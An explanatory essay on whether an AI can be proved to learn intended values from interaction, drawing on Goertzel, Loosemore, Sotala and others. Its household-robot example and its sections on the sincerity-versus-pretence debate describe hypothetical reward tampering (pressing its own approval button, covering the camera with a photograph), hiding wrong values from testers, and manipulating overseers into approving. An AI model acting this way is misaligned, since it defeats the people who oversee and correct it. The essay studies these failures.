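# Can it be proved that an AI will learn the intended values from interaction?

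## What it means for a machine to learn values from interaction

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system learns its goals from people, through their feedback, their example and its interactions with them. The alternative is for programmers to write the goals down, which is hard because nobody can list in advance everything the system must not do. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a very capable system given the task of curing cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Soares also pointed out that programmers can train machines to spot cats in videos, even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. Perhaps they can train machines to recognise good outcomes too.

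Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, described value learners as systems that learn human values and then try to act on them. Most of the difficulty is in getting from learning the values to acting on them. The intended values are the ends that the teachers or designers want the system to pursue, whether or not they can state them. Value acquisition is the process by which a system comes to pursue certain ends, not just recognise or describe them. Many designers expect good teaching to lead a system to acquire the intended values, but whether anyone can prove that it will is a separate question.

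### A household assistant learns to tidy

Suppose a household robot sees the living room through a camera on the ceiling. Each evening for 1,000 days, its owner looks round the room and, if she finds it tidy, presses an approval button on the wall. The room is a mess on some evenings, mostly early ones, and tidy on the rest. The camera image always shows correctly whether the room is tidy, and the owner presses the button every time it is tidy and only then.

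So at least three goals fit everything that happened. The assistant might pursue an orderly room (the order goal), a room that looks orderly to the camera (the camera goal) or a button that goes down (the button goal). They come apart easily enough after day 1,000:

| Situation | Room is orderly | Looks orderly to the camera | Button goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shoves the toys behind the sofa; the owner glances in from the door and approves | no | yes | yes |
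| The owner is away for a week; the assistant tidies as usual | yes | yes | no |
| A cracked lens makes the tidy room look cluttered; the owner, standing in it, approves | yes | no | yes |

The toys behind the sofa distinguish the order goal from the camera goal, the owner's absence distinguishes the order goal from the button goal, and the cracked lens distinguishes the camera goal from the button goal. If the owner wants order, the other two goals are proxies: they agree with the intended values in the situations taught and differ from them elsewhere. An assistant with the button goal has a good reason to press the button itself during the week she is away. One with the camera goal could hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a similar case, in which a system plans for futures that look good on its sensors,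 and notes that some such plans work by tampering with the cameras.

### Terms and notation

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever those actions affect and whatever sends information back. The notation here is from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) and is close to standard for very general learners. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which for the assistant is a camera image and the state of the button. The history $h_t = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$ is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next percept, $\mu(e_t \mid h_{t-1}a_t)$, and a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$.

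A reward function $R$ assigns a number to states, actions or transitions, for the agent to maximise over time. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma_t$ is a weight that keeps the total finite, the value of a policy is the expected weighted sum:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\Big]$$

In the usual set-up, the reward is part of the percept, with a button press counting as 1 and no press as 0. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ that assigns a single number to a whole history $h$, so the value of the policy becomes $\mathbb{E}[u(h)]$. A utility function can score a week as a whole, for instance by assigning 0 unless the room was orderly on the day the guests came.

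Even so, a history contains only what the agent did and perceived, and people care about more than that. In an example from Soares, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator and report that all is well. The operator, who trusts the report, may prefer what she observes in the second case, though she wouldn't if she knew the truth. Orderliness is likewise a fact about the room, not the image, so a utility function for the order goal has to score sequences of events in the world.

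A learner that does not know which reward function is right can spread its belief over several. The prior $P(R)$ is the probability it gives each candidate before seeing any evidence, and the posterior $P(R \mid D)$ is the probability after evidence $D$. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

If the assistant's prior gives each of the three goals a probability of one third, its posterior after 1,000 days is still one third for each, because what happened each evening was equally probable under all three.

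An uneven prior would break the tie, though not necessarily in the owner's favour. The best-known example is the prior of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes. AIXI considers every computable environment and reward function, and gives exponentially more prior weight to the simpler ones. No other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over that prior, although others may beat it in particular environments. A learner with such a prior would probably lean towards the button goal from the start, because the state of a button is much simpler to describe than the orderliness of a room.

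### The channels of interaction

The button is a reward channel, but the owner can also convey what she wants in other ways. She can demonstrate by tidying the room while the assistant watches, compare two ways of doing the job, or correct the robot by taking hold of its arm and steering the vase back to its shelf. She can also talk to it ("toys go in the box") or tidy alongside it, with each adjusting to the other without stopping for a lesson.

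Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one scheme covers most of these. The learner treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and translates each option into a trajectory, a course of behaviour by the robot. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the learner concludes that stopping there was better than what the robot was about to do. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence too, since somebody made the effort to arrange them.

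The scheme needs a human model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they value. Jeon and colleagues assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. For a comparison between trajectories $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ the formula is

$$P(\text{choose } \xi_1 \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ stands for a more reliable chooser. Say the assistant offers the owner two ways of clearing the toys, into the toy box or behind the sofa. Either way the camera image comes out clear and the button goes down, so only the order goal tells them apart, with 1 for the box and 0 for the sofa. At $\beta = 2$, an owner who values order picks the box with probability 0.88. If she valued only the image or the button, she would pick it half the time. She picks the box, and the posterior for the order goal rises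 from 0.33 to 0.47. After five such choices it stands at 0.89. The camera and button goals are still tied, at about 0.05 each, because none of the five questions separated them.

The 0.89 depends on the human model being right. If the owner chose the box because the sofa is an heirloom and she dislikes having it bumped, the learner has drawn the wrong conclusion, and five more choices would make it more confident in that conclusion. Even a button press can be interpreted in more than one way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as the reward itself, so a score of 1 means the trajectory is worth 1. Jeon and colleagues interpret approval as a sign that the robot did at least as well as the person expected. Under their interpretation, an owner whose expectations rise may stop pressing the button for the same room she approved of last year, and a learner that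 treats presses as the reward itself will conclude that the room got worse.

The channels also differ in how much they can reveal. A single demonstration rules out more possible rewards than a single comparison, since it shows that the person chose one trajectory over everything else they could have done. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. This is because a person can compare any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration bears only on those that begin in the same state.

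### Four things that teaching may leave behind

A taught system may have learned only to describe the values. For example, when the owner asks what a tidy room is, the assistant gives an answer she accepts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that this would solve most of the problem. In his critique of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20* reproduce, he argued that getting an AI to understand ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in the field, and he could not see what would then stop engineers from getting a machine to follow them. Soares gave a counterexample to the idea that understanding is enough. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without a qualm. Knowing a purpose therefore need not produce the motive to pursue it, but engineers with a good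 description of the values might still be able to connect it to the machine's choices, so Davis may still be right that such a machine could be built.

A system may also behave in line with the values in training, as the assistant does after 1,000 good days. Soares retells a parable from machine learning in which a program learns to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It does extremely well, even on pictures its makers had kept out of training, but then fails on new ones. The photographers had shot the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, and the program had learned to measure brightness. Although the story is not a real experiment, it illustrates that a test set from the same source as the training set has the same gaps.

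Acquiring values begins with a disposition to pursue them. An assistant with this disposition chooses actions because they lead to an orderly room, and it finds other means when the usual ones fail. If the toy box is full, for example, it clears a shelf. But an assistant with the camera goal would probably clear the shelf too, so resourcefulness alone is no evidence of which goal the system has.

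The owner needs a disposition that persists in new situations and as the assistant becomes more capable. Greater ability matters because it gives the assistant options it never had in training. An assistant with the button goal could do no harm for 1,000 days because it cannot reach the wall, then cause harm once someone fits it with a longer arm. Soares expected a sufficiently intelligent reward-trained system to behave as intended only until it gained decisive control over its reward channel. Better knowledge can also disrupt a goal. He described a system whose programmers teach it to make diamond by counting carbon atoms. When it adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything in its model of the world that counts as carbon. He also argued that the owner cannot simply test whether the disposition will persist, since a system that models its observers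 has every reason to pass their tests.

It is not always clear what it would mean for a value to survive a change in circumstances. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A machine with a perfect record of people's earlier preferences about land, but not the reasons for them, could not have worked out that most owners would lose little from the change. Similarly, the household owner may not have decided how her idea of order applies to a room she has turned into a workshop.

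### How the question arose

Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 training a machine to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building a more intelligent machine to bring about as much of that happiness as possible. Soares explains that such a system would do best by making vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures with happy faces. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

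The wiki of the online forum LessWrong traces the idea of value learning to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that a system built to maximise reward will do so even when the reward doesn't track what people intended. He proposed an agent that averages over a pool of possible utility functions, weighting each by its probability given the agent's history of interaction.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed the idea as one answer to the value-loading problem, his term for the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He thought the timing was difficult, because a machine may be too simple to represent human values early on and able to resist changes to its goals later. *Superintelligence 21*, from the same series of reading-group notes, illustrates how value learning differs from reward learning with the example of an owner who keeps calling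 certain actions "friendly". A reward learner wants to hear the word, so it gains by tricking her into saying it, while a value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, and a trick would make that evidence unreliable. One commenter objected that nothing in the data forces a machine to treat the word as evidence, as with the assistant after its 1,000 days. The reply was that a suitable prior would make it do so, which leaves the problem to whoever writes the prior.

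Soares's report, published on 29 January 2015, was the last of six setting out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). Soares wanted a learning system to notice what its training had left out and ask about it. He saw that this could go badly, because the system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and not ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest.

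Others find encouragement in how children are raised. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) compares the proposal that machines learn values during their development to the way children learn theirs. A similar hope underlies the Value Learning Thesis, the claim that a well-taught system will come to share its teachers' values. The argument for it is based on the system's architecture.

An architectural argument is an informal argument that a system will behave well because of how its designers built or taught it. One such argument might be that the assistant now pursues orderly rooms because, for 1,000 days, the owner approved only of orderly rooms.

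A proof states its assumptions about the learner, the person and the environment, and derives from them that the system will pursue the intended values in every situation the theorem covers. A proof about the assistant would need at least one assumption that distinguishes the order goal from the camera goal and the button goal, since the 1,000 days do not.

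## The argument that a well-taught system will share its teachers' values

The household assistant's 1,000 good days fit the order goal, the camera goal and the button goal equally well, so an argument that teaching works needs more than that record. The Value Learning Thesis appeals to simplicity and limited computing power. Its central idea is that a learner with little computing power will end up holding its teachers' values because holding them is easier than faking them.

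Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the breadth of human intelligence), published the thesis on his blog on 28 October 2015. A month later, he applied it to his own team's design in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015). He published the journal version as *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016).

### The thesis and its premises

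Goertzel considers a system whose general intelligence rises over time from below the human level up to it. He concludes that, under certain conditions, the system is then very likely to act, and to judge people's actions, in basic accordance with human values. He meant this to cover growing children as well as most AGIs that anyone is likely to build. Set out as premises, with the last one left implicit in his post, the argument is:

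1. The system's intelligence grows gradually to the human level.
2. People teach it some variety of human values consistently and thoroughly, through real interactions as well as in the abstract.
3. It has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.
4. Holding human values is simpler than faking them.
5. A learner with limited resources settles on whatever is simplest.

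The claim that sincerity is simpler rests on the complexity of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had often used that complexity to argue that an AI picked at random would hardly respect human values. Goertzel thought it also made the values hard to fake. He argued that keeping up a web of lies soon gets complicated, and that people who live in a foreign culture very often end up adopting it sincerely. He suggested mirror neurons as a possible mechanism. As he described them, they let the brain save resources by simulating other people with some of the machinery it uses to be itself, and he thought this reuse would be easier for a creature that shares the others' values. He allowed that the thesis may be truer of some architectures than others, and wanted developers to favour the ones where it is truer.

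The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a system that perfectly fakes human values also acts on them until it has a reason to stop. Elsewhere in the post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished on its website, Goertzel describes the stronger property that matters here. A system that isn't faking would be highly unlikely to abandon human values even if it had a good opportunity and would lose nothing by doing so.

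Goertzel didn't claim to have proved any of this, and called the thesis "only very weakly justified" from a rigorous standpoint. In the journal abstract he still rated it more solid than two theses behind Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and the other is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

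A companion thesis, the Value Evolution Thesis, covers what happens after an AGI reaches human level. Goertzel expected an AGI with human values that improves itself cautiously to develop in much the same directions as people who upgrade their own brains. He also expected the result to differ radically from present human values, which didn't worry him. It might worry the household owner, since both theses could be true of an assistant that later gives up her idea of order. Goertzel also suspected that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on values such as joy, growth and choice, in which case early teaching would matter less. But in a debate that Shapira published as *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, he said he had tried to convince himself that even a nasty superintelligence would probably become compassionate, and had not quite succeeded.

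### Loosemore's argument from everyday competence

Goertzel built on an argument by Richard Loosemore of Wells College. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) attacked a well-known scenario in which people program a superintelligent machine to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure.

Sotala, in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, explains the objection with a machine that learns increasingly hard tasks, from putting a red block on a green one and turning off the lights to writing a sonnet and discussing whether "a spring day" would do in the first line. Each task requires a good deal of knowledge about what people mean. A machine that discarded this knowledge when asked to make people happy would have discarded it earlier too, and failed the easy tests. Loosemore adds that a machine that carries out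 the drip plan, even though it knows the plan conflicts with everything it has learned about happiness, ought also to write a sonnet when asked to move a block, and would therefore be too incompetent to be unstoppable.

In the paper, Loosemore attributed the scenario to an assumed design, in which the machine reasons with explicit statements and picks whatever plan scores highest on a formula. He thought believers in the scenario also assumed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine never questions its conclusions. But a capable machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its searches have to be cut short. Loosemore thought this knowledge contradicted the doctrine, and he predicted that the machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. It would then use what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements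 adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, much as in a neural network. Such a system has no single goal statement that can go wrong. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of this design, and said there were no working AGIs of the logical kind.

Loosemore later softened the prediction. In the paper, he predicted that the machine would make itself safe, but in the essay version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he wrote that it would make itself "(probably) safer". In the discussion of that essay, he said he hadn't given enough detail about swarm relaxation to address how a system would correct itself.

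Loosemore makes a good case that a machine with the right goal would not absurdly misread it. But an assistant whose goal is a tidy camera image isn't misreading that goal when it hangs its photograph in front of the lens. It passed every earlier test because tidying was the way to get a tidy image. Knowing that it can make mistakes doesn't help much, because the assistant can doubt its reasoning about lenses without having any reason to doubt that the image is what matters.

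Loosemore quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky raises this problem about Hibbard's happiness recogniser. Even after a million training images, the simplest boundary around the happy examples may still include tiny molecular smiley faces if nothing like them came up in training. Loosemore proposes checking code that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky objected that a machine might satisfy such code by rewiring the programmers' brains, and Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire them before asking. It wouldn't if the check controls what it does, but a machine that aims to get a "yes" would have a reason to manipulate the programmers into giving one.

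### Sotala's reply

Sotala conceded that the drip scenario, taken literally, is highly unrealistic. He also thought that *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm that Loosemore had criticised, conflated two claims. The first is that an AI can do harm through indifference, as people do when they pave over an ants' nest. The second is that it is very difficult to get an AI to care about human values in the right way. Sotala thought the paper supported only the first. He no longer held the strong form of the second, partly because programs trained on simple language tasks had learned much of the world's structure as a side effect. He still defended the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most concepts.

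He described several ways in which a well-taught system might still go wrong. It might suddenly become highly intelligent before the teaching was over. It might acquire the wrong values and hide them during testing so that nobody would correct them. Or human values might leave so much open that the system would extend what it had learned in ways most people would reject. Sotala called this last possibility the Degrees of Freedom Thesis and said the Value Learning Thesis was basically the opposite.

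A machine might extend the same lessons differently from a person because people may have information that the machine lacks, such as built-in empathy. Sotala had spoken with someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who, until rather late in life, thought crying was a deliberate social strategy. This person had been socially successful, even charismatic, while treating everyone else as a player in a complicated game. This is only an anecdote, but it counts against the idea that real interactions will expose a wrong model, because this person interacted with others for years without discovering the mistake.

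Sotala's second suggestion was that many people never internalise humane values either, and behave well because others reward and punish them. He cited the saying that power corrupts. If Sotala is right, the seven billion people Loosemore counts as working examples are weaker evidence for Loosemore's argument.

Values may also depend on needs. One of Goertzel's readers, Eric L., pointed out that an AGI doesn't eat, so it might be much quicker than people to value a cow's life as highly as a person's. This fitted Sotala's view that abstract values are concepts people have come to associate with meeting their needs. In the paper on defining human values, Sotala describes them as mental representations that encode the brain's estimates of value.

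In a comment on the post, a reader named Vadim argued that learning values differs from learning other concepts. A program that recognises dogs in photographs is good enough if it is wrong one time in a thousand, because the photographs keep coming from much the same source. A system that acts on a learned value steers the world towards whatever scores highest on that value, so by design it reaches situations its lessons didn't cover. If drugs never came up in those lessons, "maximise dopamine" might fit every lesson.

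Sotala answered that this argument proves too much. Hardly anyone learns as a child that dopamine drips are wrong, yet most people reject the idea as soon as they hear it. Learning to judge ordinary cases must therefore teach people enough to judge strange ones, unless they have some extra source of information. Vadim was almost certain that they do. Another participant doubted that a machine would arrive at dopamine at all, because the training data doesn't include anyone's dopamine level. It would be like an image classifier trained on pictures of food labelling a drawing of a caffeine molecule as coffee.

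This is a good answer about dopamine, and it probably rules out many exotic proxies, but it doesn't help with proxies that the learner observes directly. Every evening, the assistant's lessons contained a camera image and the state of the button.

### Is sincerity simpler than pretence?

Description length gives simplicity an exact meaning: the number of bits in the shortest program that does the job. Suppose that learning favours short programs, so that a system with a description of $L$ bits has a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of ending up with a sincere system rather than a pretender, given the teaching data $D$, are

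$$\frac{P(\text{sincere} \mid D)}{P(\text{pretender} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{sincere})}{P(D \mid \text{pretender})} \times 2^{\,L_{\text{pretender}} - L_{\text{sincere}}}$$

In an invented example, a full model of human values takes 10,000 bits. The sincere system needs this model and another 30 bits that point to it and make it the goal, for a total of 10,030. The pretender needs the same model to predict what its teachers want to see, and another 40 bits for its own goal and the decision to hide it, for a total of 10,040. If it pretends perfectly, both systems produce the same data, so the first factor is 1 and the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of sincerity.

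The 10,000 bits cancel out, so these odds support Goertzel less than they seem to. They would be exactly the same with a model of a million bits. The complexity of human values therefore doesn't favour sincerity over pretence, since a convincing pretender has to know them just as well. The odds depend only on the few remaining bits. If the system's idea of what people value is tangled up with its ideas of what they say and what they reward, picking it out might take 50 bits instead of 30, and the odds would then be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the pretender. Description lengths also depend on the programming language, and changing the language can easily shift the comparison by more than ten bits.

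The bigger omission is that the argument considers only sincere and pretending systems. An assistant with the camera goal wants a tidy-looking image and openly pursues one, without pretending to want order. Suppose a model of tidy-looking images takes 2,000 bits and making it the goal takes another 30. The total of 2,030 bits is 8,000 fewer than the sincere system needs, so the odds favour the proxy by a factor with more than 2,400 digits. The complexity of human values counts heavily against the thesis here, because a proxy can leave out most of that complexity.

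Loosemore and Sotala could reply that an AGI needs a good model of what people want just to follow instructions. The assistant would then have the 10,000-bit model whatever its goal, so a proxy that doesn't require the model would no longer save any bits. This is a fair point, and it removes the proxy's enormous advantage. The comparison again depends on how many bits it takes to pick out each goal within what the system already knows. If the look of the room takes 25 bits and its orderliness takes 30, the proxy is still ahead by 32 to 1.

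### The running cost of pretence

Goertzel's web of lies points to a difficulty separate from the length of a pretender's description. Each time it acts, a pretender must decide what it wants, what a sincere system would do, and whether anyone would notice the difference. Computing power is limited, and a system without enough time for all this will make mistakes.

Suppose the pretender slips once in every 1,000 decisions, its teachers always notice, and a sincere system never slips in this way. The pretender's chance of making 10,000 decisions without a slip is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.000045. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of sincerity by about 22,000. In the 50-bit case, this changes the odds from 1,024 to 1 against sincerity to about 22 to 1 in its favour. This argument gets stronger with more teaching, unlike the description-length argument.

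This argument works best against a pretender that recalculates everything at each step. A pretender could do less work by behaving exactly as a sincere system would and only occasionally checking whether anyone could still stop it, which would leave few chances for mistakes. A system that has learned a proxy for the intended goal does no extra work, because it isn't pretending. An assistant with the camera goal did what it wanted on all 1,000 evenings, so it had nothing to hide and no second plan to maintain.

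### How the other premises hold up

Vadim called the premise about spare computing power very strong and asked how anyone could check it. Nobody knows how to put a useful upper limit on what a system can do with given resources, particularly if it modifies itself. A commenter who worked on OpenCog replied that developers would get a good practical sense of that limit because they know how their own algorithms scale. They could also inspect the system, or copy it and vary the copies, to rule out gross faking or overfitting, though not with a proof. Vadim answered that such intuitions can fail badly outside the cases that formed them. Someone who had studied only other animals might have used brain size to predict what humans could do, and would have missed nearly everything.

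Another, simpler difficulty is that some requests are harder than others, so a computer just powerful enough for the hardest has capacity to spare on the rest. An assistant that can plan the clearing-up after a wedding party, for example, has a lot of time to think on a day with little to do.

Most of the problem with the premise about teaching lies in the word "thoroughly". If the lessons included a situation that exposed each proxy, they would rule out every proxy, and the conclusion would follow almost immediately. But the owner can only arrange such situations for proxies she has thought of, and she can only correct what she notices. When she approved of the room with the toys behind the sofa, her approval was consistent with what she could see.

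Gradual growth gives teachers time to find mistakes while the system is still weak. To use that time, they need to know roughly when the system will pass the human level, which Vadim called a completely open problem. The system's abilities may also grow at different rates, so the assistant could be hopeless at conversation but already far better than its owner at working out what satisfies the camera.

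Whether learning finds the simplest solution depends on the learning method and on what counts as simple for that method, so the evidence has to come from actual trained systems.

### The thesis applied to OpenCog

In 2015, OpenCog was a complete design for an AGI that had been partly implemented. Programmers give the system its top-level goals, and it uses probabilistic reasoning to find actions likely to achieve them. Goertzel's provisional list had eight goals, including joy, growth, choice, novelty, human fulfilment and self-preservation. He wanted to state most of them in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. The system would learn the details of human values by doing many kinds of activities with people and, to a lesser extent, from rewards.

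Goertzel regarded the programmed goals as seeds around which the system would form goals of its own. A mathematical formula for novelty, for example, may take too long to compute, so the system devises rough estimates for different situations and pursues those instead. If the estimates are bad, it may wrongly conclude that it is finding novelty and that the estimates need no improvement. Goertzel saw that the same thing could happen with the goal of making people pleased and fulfilled. The shortage of computing power that makes pretence harder to sustain also makes the system rely on estimates, which can turn into proxies. Goertzel's design therefore has this problem even if nobody in it ever pretends.

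Goertzel concluded that OpenCog seemed to support "a limited version" of the thesis. He expected the system's values to be broadly like its teachers' but more consistent. It wouldn't care more about a starving child nearby than about one on the other side of the world, and it would be less tribal. Where modern and older values conflict, it would generally side with the modern ones. He noted that people attached to older values would be less happy with the result, and that the list of goals closely matched his own values. This is a significant concession if the question is whether a system will learn the intended values, because villagers who consistently taught an OpenCog system to put their own village first might well end up with one that didn't.

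### Simulations of value internalization

Goertzel hoped that people would soon be able to experiment with ideas like his in the lab. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses simulations to make one part of his thesis precise, which is how taught behaviour can last after the teacher has gone. The paper was not intended to test his thesis.

Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and turning on the spot carries none. While a caregiver is present, the learner receives a social reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reward learner keeps learning, and since moving forward now brings only penalties, it does best by staying still. Its performance soon falls to zero.

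Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second neural network, the internal social reward model. During the caregiver's time this network learns to predict the social reward from the state of the grid and the learner's action. Afterwards its predictions replace the missing rewards. The learner maximises

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the reward from the environment (here the cost of moving), $R_s$ the caregiver's reward, $R_i$ the internal one, and $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With this addition the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

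The internal reward also helped in harder environments. Learners that had trained with one obstacle spent another 6,000 episodes among five obstacles, guided only by the internal reward. They did better than copies that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from learners that still received the caregiver's true rewards, but ten runs of each could have missed a modest difference. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached a goal behind a boulder that only the learner could move. After the caregiver left, the learner kept clearing the way in new grids.

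Internalisation failed when there was too little teaching. In the main experiments, each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's prediction error about tenfold. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer green squares because it had found loops that the faulty model scored highly. These results give some substance to the premise about thorough teaching, at least for a task this small.

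Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also describe a failure that more data of the same kind would not fix. A caregiver might naturally reward the learner as soon as it moves the boulder, since its part in helping is then over. Without some other ability to interpret the approval, the learner would conclude that moving boulders is the goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner say their model resembles the way developers tune language models, by training a reward model on people's ratings and then training the language model to score well on it. They cite work by Tien and colleagues in which such reward models often picked up spurious correlations.

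The simulations leave out most of what Goertzel's argument is about. The learner never approaches human-level intelligence, it has no other goal to hide, and the designers built in the part that holds the caregiver's values. It also sees the whole grid accurately, so nothing can look like the green square without being it. The household assistant sees the room only through a camera. If it had an internal reward model that learned to predict the button from the camera image, it would keep tidying during the week its owner is away, whereas an assistant with the button goal might not. But that reward model would also give a photograph of a tidy room the same reward as a tidy room.

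## What a proof of value acquisition has to establish

An argument that the household assistant will come to pursue order has to lead from what the owner wants to what a physical machine does, including on days unlike the 1,000 days of teaching. It needs six claims:

1. Definition: someone has stated the intended values precisely enough to score what happens.
2. Evidence: what people do and say has a known relation to those values.
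3. Recovery: the learner works out the values from that evidence at a known rate.
4. Pursuit: the learner then acts to achieve the values it has worked out.
5. Transfer: the other claims remain true outside the situations of training.
6. Implementation: the machine that engineers build behaves like the one in the mathematics.

The architectural argument is that the assistant pursues orderly rooms because, for 1,000 days, the owner approved only of orderly rooms. Anyone who accepts this argument also accepts all six claims, probably without noticing most of them.

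### What the architectural argument takes for granted

The word "orderly" in that sentence has no single settled meaning. The owner hasn't decided what order means in her workshop, and her husband may like his newspapers on the floor. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, had to settle such matters before they could prove anything about an AI that sets taxes and public spending. They assumed that each citizen can rank any two outcomes and that these rankings are consistent, continuous and unchanging. These assumptions are enough to give each citizen a utility function. They then combined the citizens' utilities with a formula that can represent the average utility, the utility of the worst-off person or several other compromises.

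The choice of compromise matters even in a household of two. Suppose that clearing the newspapers away is worth 9 to the owner and 3 to her husband, and that a neat pile on the floor is worth 5 to each. Clearing them away has the higher average value, 6 against 5, but the pile is better for whoever is worse off, 5 against 3. Some researchers doubt that human values form a utility function, and if they are right, the definition has to take another form.

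The word "approved" also implies a claim about evidence. A button press stopped being a reliable sign of order once the assistant shoved the toys behind the sofa. A proof needs a model of the human that stays accurate when the assistant finds new ways of getting approval. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's system asks a sample of citizens how satisfied they would be in the futures it predicts, and treats their answers as their utilities. If people misjudge how satisfied they would be, the system will act on those mistaken answers.

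As for recovery, people who make architectural arguments rarely ask how many lessons are enough. Suppose the assistant wants to know how often the owner approves of a room with books stacked on the floor, and her decisions on different evenings are independent. Okamoto's inequality, from which *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), a paper on decisions with missing data, derives its sample sizes, gives an answer. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true frequency, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of evenings $n$ satisfies

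$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The assistant needs 738 evenings to estimate how often the button goes down to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 1,521 evenings, and halving the error at 95% confidence takes 2,952. So 1,000 days would be enough for only the first target, and the assistant would still learn only how often the button goes down, not what the owner wants.

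The architectural argument assumes that if the assistant works out that the owner wants order, this conclusion will control its motors. In most mathematical models it does, because the modeller defines the agent as something that maximises whatever reward it has inferred. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's system estimates the value of each action by looking several steps ahead and takes the best one. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner similarly wrote the internal reward into their learner's objective. Nobody writes such an objective into a network that learns everything from button presses. That network could contain an accurate model of order and use it only to predict when the owner will press the button.

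Transfer is a large assumption because the lessons all took place in one house, with one camera and an arm too short to reach the wall. Standard results in learning theory assume that future cases come from the same source as the training cases, and this stops being true when someone fits a longer arm. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee holds for any state of society, but it depends on a very accurate model of the world. If $p$ gives the true probabilities of what happens next and $\hat p$ gives the model's, they require, for every state and action,

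$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) < \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2}$$

The left side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the loss that society will tolerate, $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and $\Delta W$ is the gap between the best and worst possible totals. If satisfaction varies by one unit per step, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and society will tolerate a loss of 1, then $\Delta W$ is 10 and the right side is 0.000000125. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate would have to be between 49.975% and 50.025%. The model would have to be this accurate about every action in every state, including states that no society has ever been in. Berdoz and Wattenhofer recognise that this is hard to achieve and also offer a weaker guarantee, under which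 the system avoids actions that might lead to a state from which even the best policy could not produce a satisfactory result.

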